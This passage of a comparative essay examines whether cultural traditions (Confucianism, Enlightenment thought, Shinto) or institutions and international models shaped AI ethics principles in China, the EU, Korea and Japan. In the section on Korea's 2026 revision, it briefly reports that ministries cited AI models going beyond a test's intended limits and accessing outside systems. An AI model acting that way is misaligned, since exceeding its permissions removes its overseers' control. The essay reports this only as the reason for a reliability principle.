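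European law also has large exceptions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not cover police investigations or national security. A separate directive covers the police and lets governments delay or withhold notice to avoid obstructing an investigation, much like Article 35 in China. Member states can also exempt public bodies from GDPR fines. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes.

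The most important legal difference is who can stop the state. To use one of those exceptions, European police need authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's communications for the authorities. In China, the lead regulator for personal information is also a Communist Party office, and courts cannot strike down a statute.

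This difference probably owes more to political institutions than to popular attitudes. European governments had themselves passed the directive on communications records, so officials who grew up with Enlightenment ideas were willing to collect data on everyone until judges stopped them. Enlightenment writers had argued for independent courts, which may be the best case for a tradition's influence on the privacy rules. But that argument applies only to Europe, and it gives us no reason to think that Confucianism, rather than one-party rule, explains the weaker checks in China.

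### What academics write about

Differences that are hard to establish from two documents might be clearer in a larger body of writing. In *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, Jiang (2025) compared 844 Chinese-language journal articles by researchers in China with 598 English-language articles by researchers in the EU, all published between 2015 and 2024. Jiang used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify which of 29 topics each article discussed, including ethical issues, proposed solutions and the people or organisations involved. Jiang then compared the share of articles in each region that discussed each topic.

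Chinese and EU researchers both treated privacy and human autonomy as major concerns. Chinese researchers wrote more about security and about AI becoming uncontrollable, while EU researchers wrote more about transparency, fairness and inclusivity. When discussing solutions, Chinese researchers focused more on legislation, and EU researchers more on human oversight and ethical product design. The two groups moved closer in some ways, as Chinese researchers wrote more about privacy, transparency and fairness after 2019 than before, though they used the term "human rights" less.

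Jiang checked the model against 78 hand-labelled articles, using a standard score that combines the share of the model's "yes" labels that were right with the share of real cases it found. The model passed a threshold on this score for 73% of the combinations of topic and article type. Jiang dropped the three topics with the worst scores from the analysis.

The method has serious weaknesses. For each topic and type of article, Jiang checked how often the model was right on ten or fewer articles. If it was right less than half the time, the correction changed every "yes" for that topic and type to "no", and otherwise it changed nothing. A few labels could therefore remove a topic from one region's results. Also, 84% of the Chinese articles come from social science journals, compared with 45% of the EU ones, so Chinese researchers may discuss legislation more simply because more of them are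 lawyers. Only 23 of the EU articles date from before 2020, so the European trends are unreliable.

Jiang explains many of the results by culture without testing the explanations. For instance, Jiang attributes Chinese interest in legislation to trust in a virtuous government, but Fung and Etienne use the same trust to explain why the Chinese principles leave so little room for binding rules. If Confucianism can explain both a preference for legislation and a preference for self-discipline, neither finding is much evidence of its influence. The study also doesn't show what researchers meant by a word, because the model only recorded whether they discussed the topic. An article about privacy from advertisers would count the same as one about privacy from the police.

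### Where "harmony" came from

Jiang also connects several of the Chinese results to "harmony". The word appears in the first heading of the Governance Principles, 和谐友好 (*héxié yǒuhǎo*, "harmony and friendliness"), and once more below it, where the committee calls for harmony between humans and machines. The rest of that principle covers humanity's well-being, human values, public safety and respect for people's rights and interests. None of it mentions controlling extreme passions to avoid conflict, which is how Fung and Etienne explain the Confucian ideal behind the word.

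Harmony has a Confucian history. In the *Analects*, a disciple of Confucius teaches that harmony is the most valuable part of practising the rites, and Confucius teaches that a gentleman seeks harmony but not sameness. The *Zuo zhuan*, an early chronicle that became a Confucian classic, compares harmony to a soup in which the cook balances different ingredients. This kind of harmony requires some disagreement, as when a good minister tells the ruler what is wrong with a plan the ruler likes.

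By 2019 "harmony" also had a more recent history as a Party slogan. In February 2005 Hu told officials to put "building a harmonious society" at the top of their agenda, according to Xinhua's *Building harmonious society CPC's top task* (2005). In the speech, he quoted the saying that harmony is precious and cited the ancient philosophers Mozi and Mencius, but added that nobody could have achieved such ideals under the class oppression of the old society. He then turned to European socialists. Charles Fourier wrote about universal harmony in 1803, Robert Owen ran a community in Indiana called New Harmony, and Karl Marx praised an 1842 book by Wilhelm Weitling on harmony and freedom.

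Hu had practical reasons for the policy. He was worried about the gaps between city and countryside, disputes over land and demolished homes, corruption and pollution, and he argued that a harmonious society would strengthen the social basis of the Party's rule. That September he presented the idea to the United Nations as a "harmonious world" in *Construire un monde harmonieux de paix durable et de prospérité commune* (2005). In October 2006 the Party's Central Committee adopted a decision on the harmonious society, which made harmony an "essential attribute" of Chinese socialism, according to a report from the Japan Institute of International Affairs. Harmony has been one of the Party's twelve "core socialist values" since 2012. Meanwhile, Chinese internet users began jokingly calling censored posts "harmonised".

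An official committee in 2019 could therefore have chosen the word "harmony" without drawing on Confucius. The idea is not specific to his tradition either. The legal historian He Qinhua, writing about Hu's policy in 2005, traced the ideal of harmony to Pythagoras, Heraclitus and Plato as well as to Confucius and Mencius.

Hu probably chose the word "harmony" because centuries of Confucian teaching had made it attractive, which makes it the most plausible case of a tradition's influence on the Chinese text. But the influence seems to have come through the Party and to have affected the vocabulary more than the content. The committee's 2021 norms still included harmony between humans and machines, but only as one item under human well-being. The first commitment of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's foreign ministry published in 2023, repeats the 2019 phrases about the common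 well-being of humanity, public safety and people's rights and interests, but leaves out harmony between humans and machines. Officials kept most of the principle without the word, which suggests that the principle didn't depend much on it.

The table sorts the differences by kind and gives the most plausible source of each.

| Item | Kind of difference | Most plausible source |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness: "as much as possible" | None in the original | The English translation |
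| Fairness: regions and industries | Textual | Party development policy |
| Transparency: "continuously improve" | Textual | The type of document |
| Privacy against the state | Textual in 2019; legal in who can enforce limits | Political institutions, which in Europe owe something to the Enlightenment |
| Harmony | Textual | A Party slogan with Confucian and socialist roots |

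## How Korea's ethics principles were drafted

We have more direct evidence of how Korea's 2020 principles were drafted than of why the Chinese committee wrote "harmony", which we can only infer from the text and Party history. For *South Korean Public Value Coproduction Towards "AI for Humanity"* (2022), You Jeen Ha interviewed nine people from government, industry, academia and citizen groups about the Korean principles and studied the official documents. The sample is small, and the interviewees were looking back on a finished process. But interviews can reveal what drafters considered and dropped, which a published text can't.

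### Nine months in 2020

The science ministry (과기정통부) described how the principles were drafted in a December 2020 press release. A national AI strategy had promised ethics standards a year earlier. In April 2020 the ministry set up a research group, which Ha describes as a working group of law and ethics scholars. The group analysed the main AI principles from Korea and abroad, related the results to theoretical work in moral philosophy, and wrote a draft. Experts (70, according to Ha) then reviewed the draft over three months. The ministry published it on 27 November, held a public hearing on 7 December and presented the final text to a presidential committee on 23 December.

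Most of Ha's interviewees described a move from a more Confucian framework to modern language that people of other generations and cultures could follow. This suggests that Confucian ideas were part of the discussion and not just read into the result afterward, though the interviewees were describing how those ideas became less prominent.

The change probably came early. Jo reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines* that the November draft already had "humanity" as its highest value, with three principles and ten requirements below it, as in the final text. So the scholars and expert reviewers had settled the framework before the public hearing. The ministry's timetable shows that they began with other people's AI principles and turned to philosophy afterwards, though the ministry didn't name the philosophers.

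### The Three Bonds

One interviewee thought that Confucianism had survived the editing and that the three main principles still derive from the Three Bonds (*samgang*), those between ruler and subject, father and son, and husband and wife. In each pair the first person guides the second, who owes loyalty, obedience or fidelity. Chinese scholars of the Han dynasty grouped the three bonds together centuries after Confucius, and Korea's Joseon dynasty (1392–1910) built much of its public morality on them. In the 1430s King Sejong had scholars compile an illustrated book about loyal subjects, filial children and devoted wives, so that people who couldn't read could learn from it.

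The three principles of 2020 are human dignity, the common good of society, and the "purposiveness" of technology, which means that people should develop and use AI ethically, as a tool for human life. These principles are hard to pair with the bonds, because each bond joins two people of unequal rank. The ministry wrote of rights that belong equally to every human being, and the common good isn't a relationship between two parties.

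The fact that Korea has three basic principles is also weak evidence of influence from a religious or philosophical tradition, because Japan's council chose three basic values in 2019, and the EU's expert group began its guidelines with three components of trustworthy AI (lawful, ethical and robust).

The claim is more plausible if the interviewee meant only that the principles contain a hierarchy that places humans above the machines that serve them. The ministry did write that AI is a means for human beings. But Kant also ranked persons above things, and European and Japanese drafters also wanted humans to stay in control of AI. A tool is also unlike the subject or son in the Three Bonds, who is a person with duties he can fail in. The KAIST code is much closer to the Three Bonds because it ranks people.

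The ministry also qualified the hierarchy in an appendix. It denied endorsing "human species-centrism" or human selfishness, and explained that by AI it did not mean a conscious machine or an independent person. The appendix sounds as though academic philosophers wrote it, expecting objections from their peers.

I wouldn't dismiss the interviewee entirely. Someone who sees the Three Bonds in a text may support it more readily, as in Rawls's overlapping consensus. Confucianism would then be one reason people accepted the principles, even if the principles didn't come from it.

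### Traditional words in the Korean text

Neither the 2020 text nor the 2026 one names the Confucian virtue *ren*, filial piety, loyalty or the Three Bonds. The highest value in 2020 is translated as "humanity", a word translators also often use for *ren*, but the Korean term is *inganseong* (인간성), an ordinary word for human nature or humaneness. *Ren* is *in* (仁) in Korean, and it shares only its sound with the first syllable of *inganseong*, which means "person" (人).

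The best candidate for Confucian influence is in the 2020 preface, where the ministry wrote that AI should "preserve and cultivate" (보존하고 함양) the character peculiar to human beings. Mencius taught people to preserve the mind and nourish their nature, and Korean Confucians turned this teaching into a set phrase. The ministry's verbs and its word for character share their main Chinese roots with that phrase. The word for "cultivate", *hamyang*, also has a long history in Confucian writing on self-cultivation.

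This could be a trace of the earlier framework or standard official Korean, since civil servants use *hamyang* for improving almost anything, including civic awareness and digital skills. The ministry used the phrase in the preface but not in the three principles or the ten requirements. In 2026 the ministries replaced it with a phrase about strengthening creativity and problem-solving.

The phrase *hongik ingan* (홍익인간), "benefiting humanity broadly", appears in neither text, though it would suit a document on AI very well. It comes from the myth of Dangun, the legendary founder of the first Korean kingdom, which the Buddhist monk Iryeon recorded in the thirteenth century. The idea is arguably present, since the ministries acting jointly (관계부처 합동) wrote in 2026 of a future in which all humanity shares evenly in AI's benefits. But that sentence also fits the OECD's idea of inclusive growth,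 and nothing in it suggests that the idea came from the myth rather than the OECD.

A 2026 note uses the Korean word for harmony, *johwa*, in a request that the government reconcile legitimate uses of data, such as research and journalism, with people's rights over their own information. A keyword search would count this as a reference to harmony, but the passage is about balancing two interests.

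### The OECD as a model

Ha's interviewees named Korea's experience at the OECD as a model. A Korean official had chaired the OECD's expert group, and the science ministry mentioned in its press release that Korea had played a leading part in the OECD recommendation.

Some of the 2020 wording fits this account. The first requirement combines human rights with "democratic values", as the OECD's principles do, and the ministry paired safety with robustness. But the structure is closer to the EU's. The European experts derived seven "key requirements" from a few ethical principles, for developers to meet throughout a system's life cycle. The Korean scholars likewise derived ten "key requirements" for the whole life cycle from three principles. The OECD may have been mostly a model for organising the drafting.

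Two of the ten requirements, solidarity and "publicness", are less common abroad. Solidarity is the rarest principle in Jobin and colleagues' count, and publicness means using AI for the public good. A search for Confucian concern with the group might start with these two. The drafters had a recent local precedent for publicness, which was one of four principles in a 2018 Korean government charter, along with accountability, controllability and transparency. Under solidarity, the ministry listed relations between groups, care for future generations, fair participation and international cooperation. These themes are familiar from United Nations documents, and none of them involves the graded family duties that set Confucian ethics apart.

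The borrowing is easier to demonstrate in the 2026 principles. The ministries addressed them to "AI actors", with the English term in brackets, and defined these as people and organisations that play a real role in the AI life cycle or are otherwise involved in it. The first part of that definition is nearly the same as the OECD's. The ministries took their definition of an AI system from the AI Basic Act, and it also follows the OECD's closely, including the reference to varying levels of autonomy and adaptiveness.

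### The 2026 revision

The ministry and a government research institute, KISDI, began the revision in December 2025. Digital Today reports that they appointed an advisory committee of nine and a drafting group of eight, with experts in fields such as AI technology, law and philosophy. The two groups had held seven meetings by April. They also reviewed Korean and foreign examples, according to Asia Economy's *Draft of National AI Ethics Principles Unveiled*. The ministry published a first draft in May, a second on 14 August and the final text later that month.

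| | December 2020 | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three values (in 2020, "principles") | Human dignity; common good of society; purposiveness of technology | Human dignity; common good of society; trustworthiness of technology | Human dignity; common good of society; sustainability of humanity |
| Principles (in 2020, "requirements") | Human rights; privacy; diversity; prevention of harm; publicness; solidarity; data management; accountability; safety; transparency | Human autonomy; privacy; fairness and inclusiveness; sustainability; safety; transparency | Human-centredness; privacy; fairness and inclusiveness; accountability; safety; reliability; transparency |

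The drafters kept dignity and the common good throughout but changed the third value twice. In the last change, they moved sustainability from the principles to the values and replaced trustworthiness with a principle of reliability. If they had thought of the three values as a traditional set, they would presumably have been more reluctant to replace one.

The public had more influence this time. 최 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*, reports that the ministry received 116 written comments on the May draft and responded by adding accountability as a separate principle. Money Today reports 153 opinions over the whole revision, from industry, civil society, academia and the general public.

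The reported comments were practical. At the public debate that the Ministry of Science and ICT held on 14 August, civil society groups wanted protection of basic rights and a way for injured people to get redress, and companies wanted guidance they could apply. A safety manager at Kakao, a Korean internet company, objected to a passage on disclosing training data, according to Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026). He worried that it would influence legislation on a question lawmakers hadn't settled. Under the final explanatory notes, suppliers should still give the sources of copyrighted material, but the ministries added that the notes create no new duties.

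Recent events also affected the content. To explain the revision, the relevant ministries (관계부처 합동) cited cases in which AI models had gone beyond the intended limits of a test and accessed outside systems. Under the new reliability principle, people should keep AI within its intended purpose and permissions.

Some features of the final text could be read as Confucian, but they have other possible explanations. The ministries listed separate duties for suppliers, for users, and for government and society, and expected more of those with more power. They also told ordinary users to think for themselves and not to blame AI for their own decisions, which a Confucian might call self-cultivation. Officials attributed the emphasis on users to the spread of generative AI, whose safety depends partly on how people use it. Expecting more of those with more power also has a precedent in climate diplomacy,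 where the idea that richer countries should carry more of the burden has been standard since the 1990s.

### Ends and means

The most philosophical sentence in the 2026 text is the definition of dignity, with its call to respect every person "not as a means but as an end in itself". The May draft already had a version of this sentence, so it came from the advisory group or the officials, not the public comments.

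The 2020 definition was also Kantian, though less obviously. The ministry wrote that human beings, who have a body and reason, have a value that is not exchangeable with that of machines. In the same book as his principle about ends and means, Kant wrote that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but that something with dignity has no equivalent. The 2020 account of the common good, however, is closer to utilitarianism, because it describes society as pursuing the well-being and happiness "of as many people as possible".

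Enlightenment thought, particularly Kant's, probably shaped the 2026 definition through Korea's courts. Article 10 of the constitution guarantees human worth and dignity. In a 2016 decision on overcrowded prison cells, the Constitutional Court held that dignity requires respecting every person as an end in themselves and rules out treating anyone as a mere means to another purpose. The ministries' wording is very close to this, and the legal experts in the advisory group would probably have known such decisions. Korean judges have learned a lot from German constitutional law, where the idea owes much to Kant.

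The ministries also left out Kant's word "merely". Kant did not object to hiring a cook, as long as the employer also respected the cook as a person. Taken literally, the Korean sentence would forbid using anyone's services. People who leave out the word are usually repeating a familiar formula rather than working from Kant's philosophy.

Judging by the next lines, the ministries probably did not mean anything Confucian by it. They described a human being as the master of his or her own life, who judges and chooses, and added that anyone can take part in decisions about how to make and use AI. Under the common good, they wrote that members of society must judge together what their common interest is, which differs greatly from the Confucian ideal of government by virtuous leaders.

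### Who the text is for

Korean officials sometimes put traditional language in modern documents. Korea's Framework Act on Education names *hongik ingan* as the ideal of education. The Character Education Promotion Act, which parliament passed in 2014, lists propriety (*ye*) and filial piety (*hyo*) among the core virtues that schools should teach, with the Chinese characters in brackets. So the drafters of the AI principles had this vocabulary available in current law but didn't use it.

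The intended audience may explain the difference. The education laws are about bringing up Korean children, but the AI principles also have to work for foreign companies and governments. Ryu Je-myeong, a vice-minister, told reporters in May that he wanted the principles to become "a global benchmark". This explanation fits the reason Ha's interviewees gave for the change of language in 2020. Many younger Koreans would also dislike a text based on the Three Bonds, which put husbands above wives. Korea only abolished the legal position of family head, which normally went to men, in 2008.

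In 2020, Confucian ideas seem to have entered the drafting through the people who took part. A phrase in the preface may come from those ideas, but the drafters removed them from the parts that others would compare, quote and apply. Researchers who have only the published text could easily miss this influence. They could also overestimate it, because a tradition that the drafters discussed and then set aside did not determine what they wrote.

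## Society 5.0, Shinto and Japanese attitudes to robots

Korean drafters apparently discussed Confucian ideas that hardly appear in their published principles. Many writers think religion's influence is much easier to see in Japan. They argue that Shinto and Buddhism teach people to find spirit in things, that the Japanese therefore welcome robots and AI, and that government policy reflects this attitude. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because the Japanese could like robots for reasons unrelated to religion, or like them because of Shinto and still have a government that takes its AI principles from the OECD.

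### Spirits in tools

The Japanese researcher Naho Kitano made the religious argument in the mid-2000s. It goes roughly like this:

1. People in Japan have traditionally believed that spirits live in natural things, such as mountains and trees, and in artificial ones too.
2. A tool gains its spirit through long use and becomes closely connected with its owner. This is why people hold memorial services for worn-out needles and dolls.
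3. A robot is also a tool that somebody owns and uses, so it can take a place in ordinary social life without threatening anyone.

Kitano connected this with *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which she understood as keeping good order among the members of a community. A robot with a responsible owner can fit into that order.

In a 2006 article, the American scholar of religion Robert Geraci applied a similar idea to researchers. He argued that Japanese engineers prefer to build humanoid robots partly because Shinto and Buddhism treat the natural world, including the human body, as sacred. He thought American researchers were more interested in intelligence without a body because Christians hope to exchange earthly life for a purified one.

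Both arguments are about robots, while most AI governance documents are mainly about software. A program that scores loan applications has no body, and people do not hold funerals for such software. Even if the arguments are right about robots, it is therefore unclear how much of them applies to AI principles. An official who calls AI a tool does not contradict Kitano, however, because in her account something can have a spirit and still be a tool.

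Jecker and Nakazawa make a similar case and add that religion in Japan is more about practice than belief. Many people who consider themselves non-religious celebrate births with Shinto rites, marry in Christian ceremonies and mourn their dead with Buddhist ones. This makes the argument harder to test, since someone who says they don't believe in Shinto may still have absorbed its attitude to objects.

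### What surveys find

The best figures supporting the cultural view come from a 2020 Pew Research Center report that Jecker and Nakazawa cite. In Japan, 65% of respondents said that AI had been good for society, compared with 47% in the United States. The shares were slightly higher, though, in Singapore (72%), South Korea (69%), India (67%) and Taiwan (66%). These gaps are small, but the figures don't suggest that the Japanese are unusually enthusiastic about AI by Asian standards.

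In a study published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. Its 14 questions covered interacting with robots, their influence on society, and emotions in dealing with them. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative.

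This sample averaged fewer than 70 people per country, and the researchers recruited about half of them at universities and half through online communities for owners and fans of AIBO robot dogs. People in the AIBO communities liked robots more than the others did, so differences in recruitment could easily distort a comparison between countries. The result is still some evidence against the view that a heritage of animism has a large effect on attitudes to robots.

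People may also give the answers they think others expect. Karl MacDorman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in a 2009 study of staff at an American and a Japanese university. They used implicit tests, which measure how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs, on the assumption that people are faster when they already associate the two. The Japanese staff reported far more experience with robots, yet both groups associated humans more strongly than robots with pleasant words, and robots more strongly than humans with weapons. University staff are not typical of either country, but if Shinto had removed the fear of dangerous machines, one would expect this kind of test to show it.

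More recent surveys ask about AI instead of robots:

- **Use.** Japan's communications ministry reported in its 2025 white paper that 26.7% of Japanese respondents had used generative AI, compared with 81.2% in China, 68.8% in the United States and 59.2% in Germany. Japanese non-users mostly said that they did not need it or did not know how to use it.
- **Concern.** In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16% of South Koreans. Japan was somewhere in between.
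- **Trust.** Researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study. They found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

These low usage figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the Japanese are especially eager to bring AI into their lives. Low use does not prove dislike, since a person can be fond of robots and have no need for a chatbot. The evidence supports the weaker claim that people in Japan tend to worry less about AI than Americans do.

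### Whether religion explains the attitudes

Shinto is a poor explanation even for this weaker claim. South Koreans seem at least as relaxed about AI as the Japanese, and they have no Shinto tradition. Buddhism might explain a pattern across several Asian countries, but not the high figure in India, where Buddhists are a tiny minority. Hindus also honour tools and machines in an annual festival, so a defender of the religious explanation could appeal to a wider Asian respect for objects. But that explanation would no longer be specific to Japan, and it would also have to cover Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea.

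The trust figures suggest that economic conditions matter too. People in a country where technology has recently raised living standards have good reason to expect further gains. In Japan, the economic reason for optimism is a shortage of workers. Frimpong (2024), in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, attributes Japan's positive view of AI to a culture that values harmony and has made robots part of everyday life. But he also notes that Japanese people see AI as complementing human workers, especially in care for the elderly. A shortage of carers gives people less reason to fear that robots will take carers' jobs.

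None of this rules out a religious influence, but comparing countries is a bad way to find one, because Japan differs from the United States in so many other ways. A better study would compare people within Japan, such as those who take part in memorial services for objects and those who don't, while controlling for age, education and experience with robots. If the first group were much fonder of robots, that would be evidence for Kitano's argument. It still wouldn't explain why popular Japanese images of robots in the 1930s, when the state supported Shinto, were so often threatening.

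### The plans and the principles

A religious attitude could affect policy even if surveys are too crude to detect it. The obvious place to look for such an effect is Society 5.0, which Shinzo Abe's government introduced in its 2016 science and technology plan. The name comes from dividing history into five stages: hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial, information and "super smart". In the last stage, people would get the goods and services they needed, when they needed them and in the right amount, whatever their age, sex, region or language.

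Wright (2023), in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, sees Society 5.0 as largely a new name for the "information society", which Japanese officials and companies had promoted since the late 1960s. They had promised that it would bring less manual work, more creativity, an end to social problems and even new ethical standards. On this reading, Society 5.0 continues a Japanese tradition of economic planning rather than a religious or philosophical one.

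The most animist-sounding passage is an official description of Society 5.0 that Jecker and Nakazawa quote. In it, officials foresee general-purpose robots "utilized as family members in daily life". A robot that belongs to the family is close to what Kitano had in mind. But "utilized" suits a tool better than a relative, and the officials immediately gave the robots a practical purpose, "solving the problem of nursing care".

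The Moonshot programme, which funds very ambitious research, offers mixed evidence for Geraci's theory. Its third goal is to develop robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people, and officials want these robots to "grow in harmony with human life", as Geraci would expect. However, the first goal is to free people from the limits of "body, brain, space, and time" by 2050, partly through remotely controlled avatars. Jecker and Nakazawa describe one project under this goal, led by the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, which has "Liberation from Biological Limitations" in its title. Geraci thought American researchers wanted this kind of escape from the body because of Christianity. He could answer that an avatar is still a body, but his theory would then fit almost any moving machine.

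Other Moonshot goals concern early detection of disease, recycling, food and quantum computers. The membership of the council that formulated the goals suggests the influence of fiction more clearly than that of religion. According to Wright, one of its seven members was the science fiction novelist Taiyo Fujii.

Japan's Social Principles (2019) contain even less that one could connect with Shinto. The drafting council based them on three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Diversity and inclusion would let people with different backgrounds and ways of thinking pursue their own well-being. Sustainability meant using AI to reduce social disparities and deal with problems such as climate change.

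In the Japanese version, the council gave the English name of each value in brackets, which suggests it wanted readers to connect them with international discussion. It called diversity an ideal "in the modern world" and tied sustainability to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

The council named no religious or philosophical tradition as a source for any of its seven principles. In the text that Japan's Cabinet Office published, the council mentioned religion only when it said that AI should not lead to religious discrimination and that people should cross boundaries, including religious ones, to innovate. It asked developers to study ethics but did not mention a particular school.

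In its principle on innovation, the council hoped for progress "as people evolve together with AI", a phrase that could support a view of AI as a partner. But it also chose to regard AI as "highly complex information systems in general" rather than as any particular technology, and insisted that people must decide what they are using AI for. All of this is compatible with a belief in spirits in machines, but nothing in the text suggests that the council held one.

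Later plans give similar reasons for promoting AI. Terakawa and Sanz explain in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* that the AI Promotion Act requires a headquarters chaired by the prime minister to draw up the AI Basic Plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025, with a subtitle about Japan's revival through trustworthy AI. Its four policies are to use AI, create it, make it more trustworthy and work together with it. The last policy is about changes to industry, employment, institutions and skills, though "working together" may suggest a partnership with AI.

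In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's AI policy office made the case for AI in slides on the current state of policy. The slides show the working-age population outside Tokyo falling by about 15 million over thirty years. Real wages per person rose by about 3% over thirty years, compared with about 50% in the United States, and business investment stayed flat. Officials hope that AI, robots and self-driving vehicles will cut working hours by 17.2%, equivalent to adding about 12 million workers. They also cite a national strength, the skill of Japanese workers on the *genba* (the factory floor or other workplace), but only as a source of practical knowledge for AI.

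### A rule for AI itself

The strongest candidate for a trace of animism is Article 9 of the *Ethical Guidelines* (2017) of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), a learned society. It requires AI to follow the same guidelines as JSAI's members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". The other articles mostly cover researchers' duties to obey the law, respect privacy, be fair and warn the public of dangers. JSAI set up the ethics committee behind the guidelines in 2014, after critics attacked as sexist the cover of its journal, which showed a robot maid as a young woman with a broom.

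This is surprising in a professional code, and it suggests a much less rigid boundary between people and machines than the one in the EU Ethics Guidelines. In a tradition where a needle can have a spirit, a sufficiently advanced AI might also be able to join society. Wright connects the provision with techno-animism, which many AI researchers describe as a key difference between Japan and the West.

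The committee's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, explained the article differently, without mentioning Shinto or Buddhism. Matsuo (2017) compared the article with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and thought that cartoons such as *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*, which is about a robot cat from the future, made it easy for Japanese people to imagine AI as a member of society. He also mentioned the European debate on legal personhood for robots. The article was meant to start a discussion of what it means to be a member of society.

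The committee already had Asimov in mind in June 2016, when it worried in its slides that people outside the field might hastily issue something like "three laws of AI". One of its nine members, Satoshi Hase, wrote science fiction. At a public meeting in May 2017, according to JSAI's *【Report】Open Discussion* (2017), Matsuo said that the technology the article applied to did not exist yet. Another member, Arisa Ema, classed the article as "ethical AI", meaning AI that itself acts morally. She pointed out that two international initiatives, from the engineering association IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, also covered this subject. Both organisations are based in the United States.

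Religion could have influenced the committee through Astro Boy if the cartoons themselves express an animist culture, but the connection would be very indirect. Jecker and Nakazawa note that Astro Boy also obeys Asimov's laws, so the character has American sources as well. The European Parliament considered a legal status for advanced robots in the same month that the society published its guidelines, and its interest can be explained without Shinto.

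Article 9 also fits poorly with animism as Kitano describes it. In that account, a needle gains its spirit through long use. The committee instead made membership depend on following rules, which is closer to how a profession admits new members.

The rest of the guidelines look ordinary in Japanese too. In the Japanese original, members must protect human rights "and dignity" (尊厳), but the English version leaves dignity out, so Japanese researchers evidently did not add the word just to please foreigners. The English version is also stricter, because members must "comply" with guidelines that they only have to try to follow in the Japanese.

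### What the drafters discussed

Article 9 had a good chance of influencing the government. Matsuo, Ema and Koichi Hori, all members of the society's committee, joined the council that wrote the Social Principles. The minutes of the council's first meeting on 8 May 2018, 内閣府 (Cabinet Office), *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), show that the secretariat named the society's guidelines among the texts to consider. Matsuo told the meeting that the guidelines stated the obvious, that researchers should develop AI for human happiness, and did not mention Article 9. He spent more time on industry, warning that ethics would be pointless unless Japan could compete.

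A representative of the AI company Preferred Networks even argued that picturing AI as Doraemon or Astro Boy, cartoon characters that had helped to justify Article 9, made the debate less precise. The final principles give duties to governments, companies, developers and users, but none to AI.

The presentations and the first five members' comments contain no appeal to Shinto, Buddhism or Japanese ideas about objects. The chair wanted the council to show the world Japan's ideals, but left open what these were. Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony's computer science laboratories, came closest to appealing to national character. He compared the constant retraining of AI systems to *suriawase*, the careful mutual adjustment of parts that Japanese manufacturers do well, and thought this could give them an advantage.

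The meeting also helps to explain the three principles in Japan's list that had no counterpart in the Chinese, EU, Korean or OECD headings.

| Principle | Related proposal in May 2018 | Concern behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Education and literacy | Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan wanted everyone to learn mathematics and data science, and children to try AI at school | Speeding up the use of AI |
| Fair competition | Ataka wanted companies to share their profits with the places they serve | Dominance by companies from one country |
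| Innovation | Hiroaki Kitano wanted to spread AI's benefits as quickly as possible, with safeguards but no regulation for its own sake | Japan's losses to American and Chinese companies |

The most distinctive principles on the Japanese list closely match proposals made at the council's first meeting. The match is especially close for education, where the final text includes a call for schools to teach everyone the basics of "AI, mathematics, and data science". The members who made these proposals gave economic reasons, but this does not prove that the council adopted the principles for the same reasons ten months later.

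Ataka also suggested a rule against sharing cutting-edge technical knowledge in languages other than English, because so much of it was appearing only in Chinese. Matsuo thought this could be a very effective strategy. The rule would presumably have applied to Japanese as well, so it would have been a strange idea for people trying to put Japanese culture into the principles. Hori was uneasy with the talk of winning and losing, and preferred to ask what would be good for humanity.

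Some evidence of what happened later comes from Wright, who in 2021 interviewed three experts from the committees behind Japan's principles. The sample is small, and the interviews were in English, years after the events. One council member said the council had compared and combined existing international principles. The minutes support this, since they show members checking their wording closely against the EU guidelines.

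The interviewees disagreed about the name of an earlier body, the communications ministry's "Conference toward AI Network Society". One thought the idea of people and AI systems connected in a network was inherently Japanese, because it lacked the Western separation of subject and object. Another attributed the name to a struggle between three ministries over which should be in charge of AI. The communications ministry was responsible for networks, while its rivals dealt with industry and with science. The second explanation is more convincing, because it accounts for the word "network". Both could still be true, if officials chose the term to defend their ministry's claim to AI and a member later found a philosophy in it.

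The same body's 2017 draft guidelines referred to people living "in harmony with AI networks". The Japanese word is *kyōsei* (共生), "living together". It may have a religious source, since a movement founded in the 1920s by the Buddhist priest Shiio Benkyō has a name that uses the same characters. But biologists also use the word for symbiosis, and officials use it for living with foreign residents or people with disabilities. The drafters of the guidelines combined it with human dignity and individual autonomy. Wright notes that they also dropped the society's idea that AI itself should follow the principles.

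The *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, keeps the 2019 values and still describes AI as a tool. It says the ministries restructured the principles to match overseas ones, including the OECD's. Its nearest equivalent to the society's Article 9 is "alignment", which means adjusting an AI model so that it behaves as people intend. It describes alignment as work for the developer, not as a condition for the AI to join society.

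Some members of the council wanted a principle against the military development or use of AI, to match Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which renounces war. One member called the idea "uniquely Japanese". Ataka had already proposed a ban on using AI in weapons at the first meeting, though without mentioning the constitution. According to Wright's interviewee, most members hesitated to put something so political in an official document, and the council dropped the idea so that other countries, particularly the United States and China, could accept the principles. The interviewee concluded that the published text reflected no specifically Japanese values.

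## Whether culture explains Japan's preference for soft law

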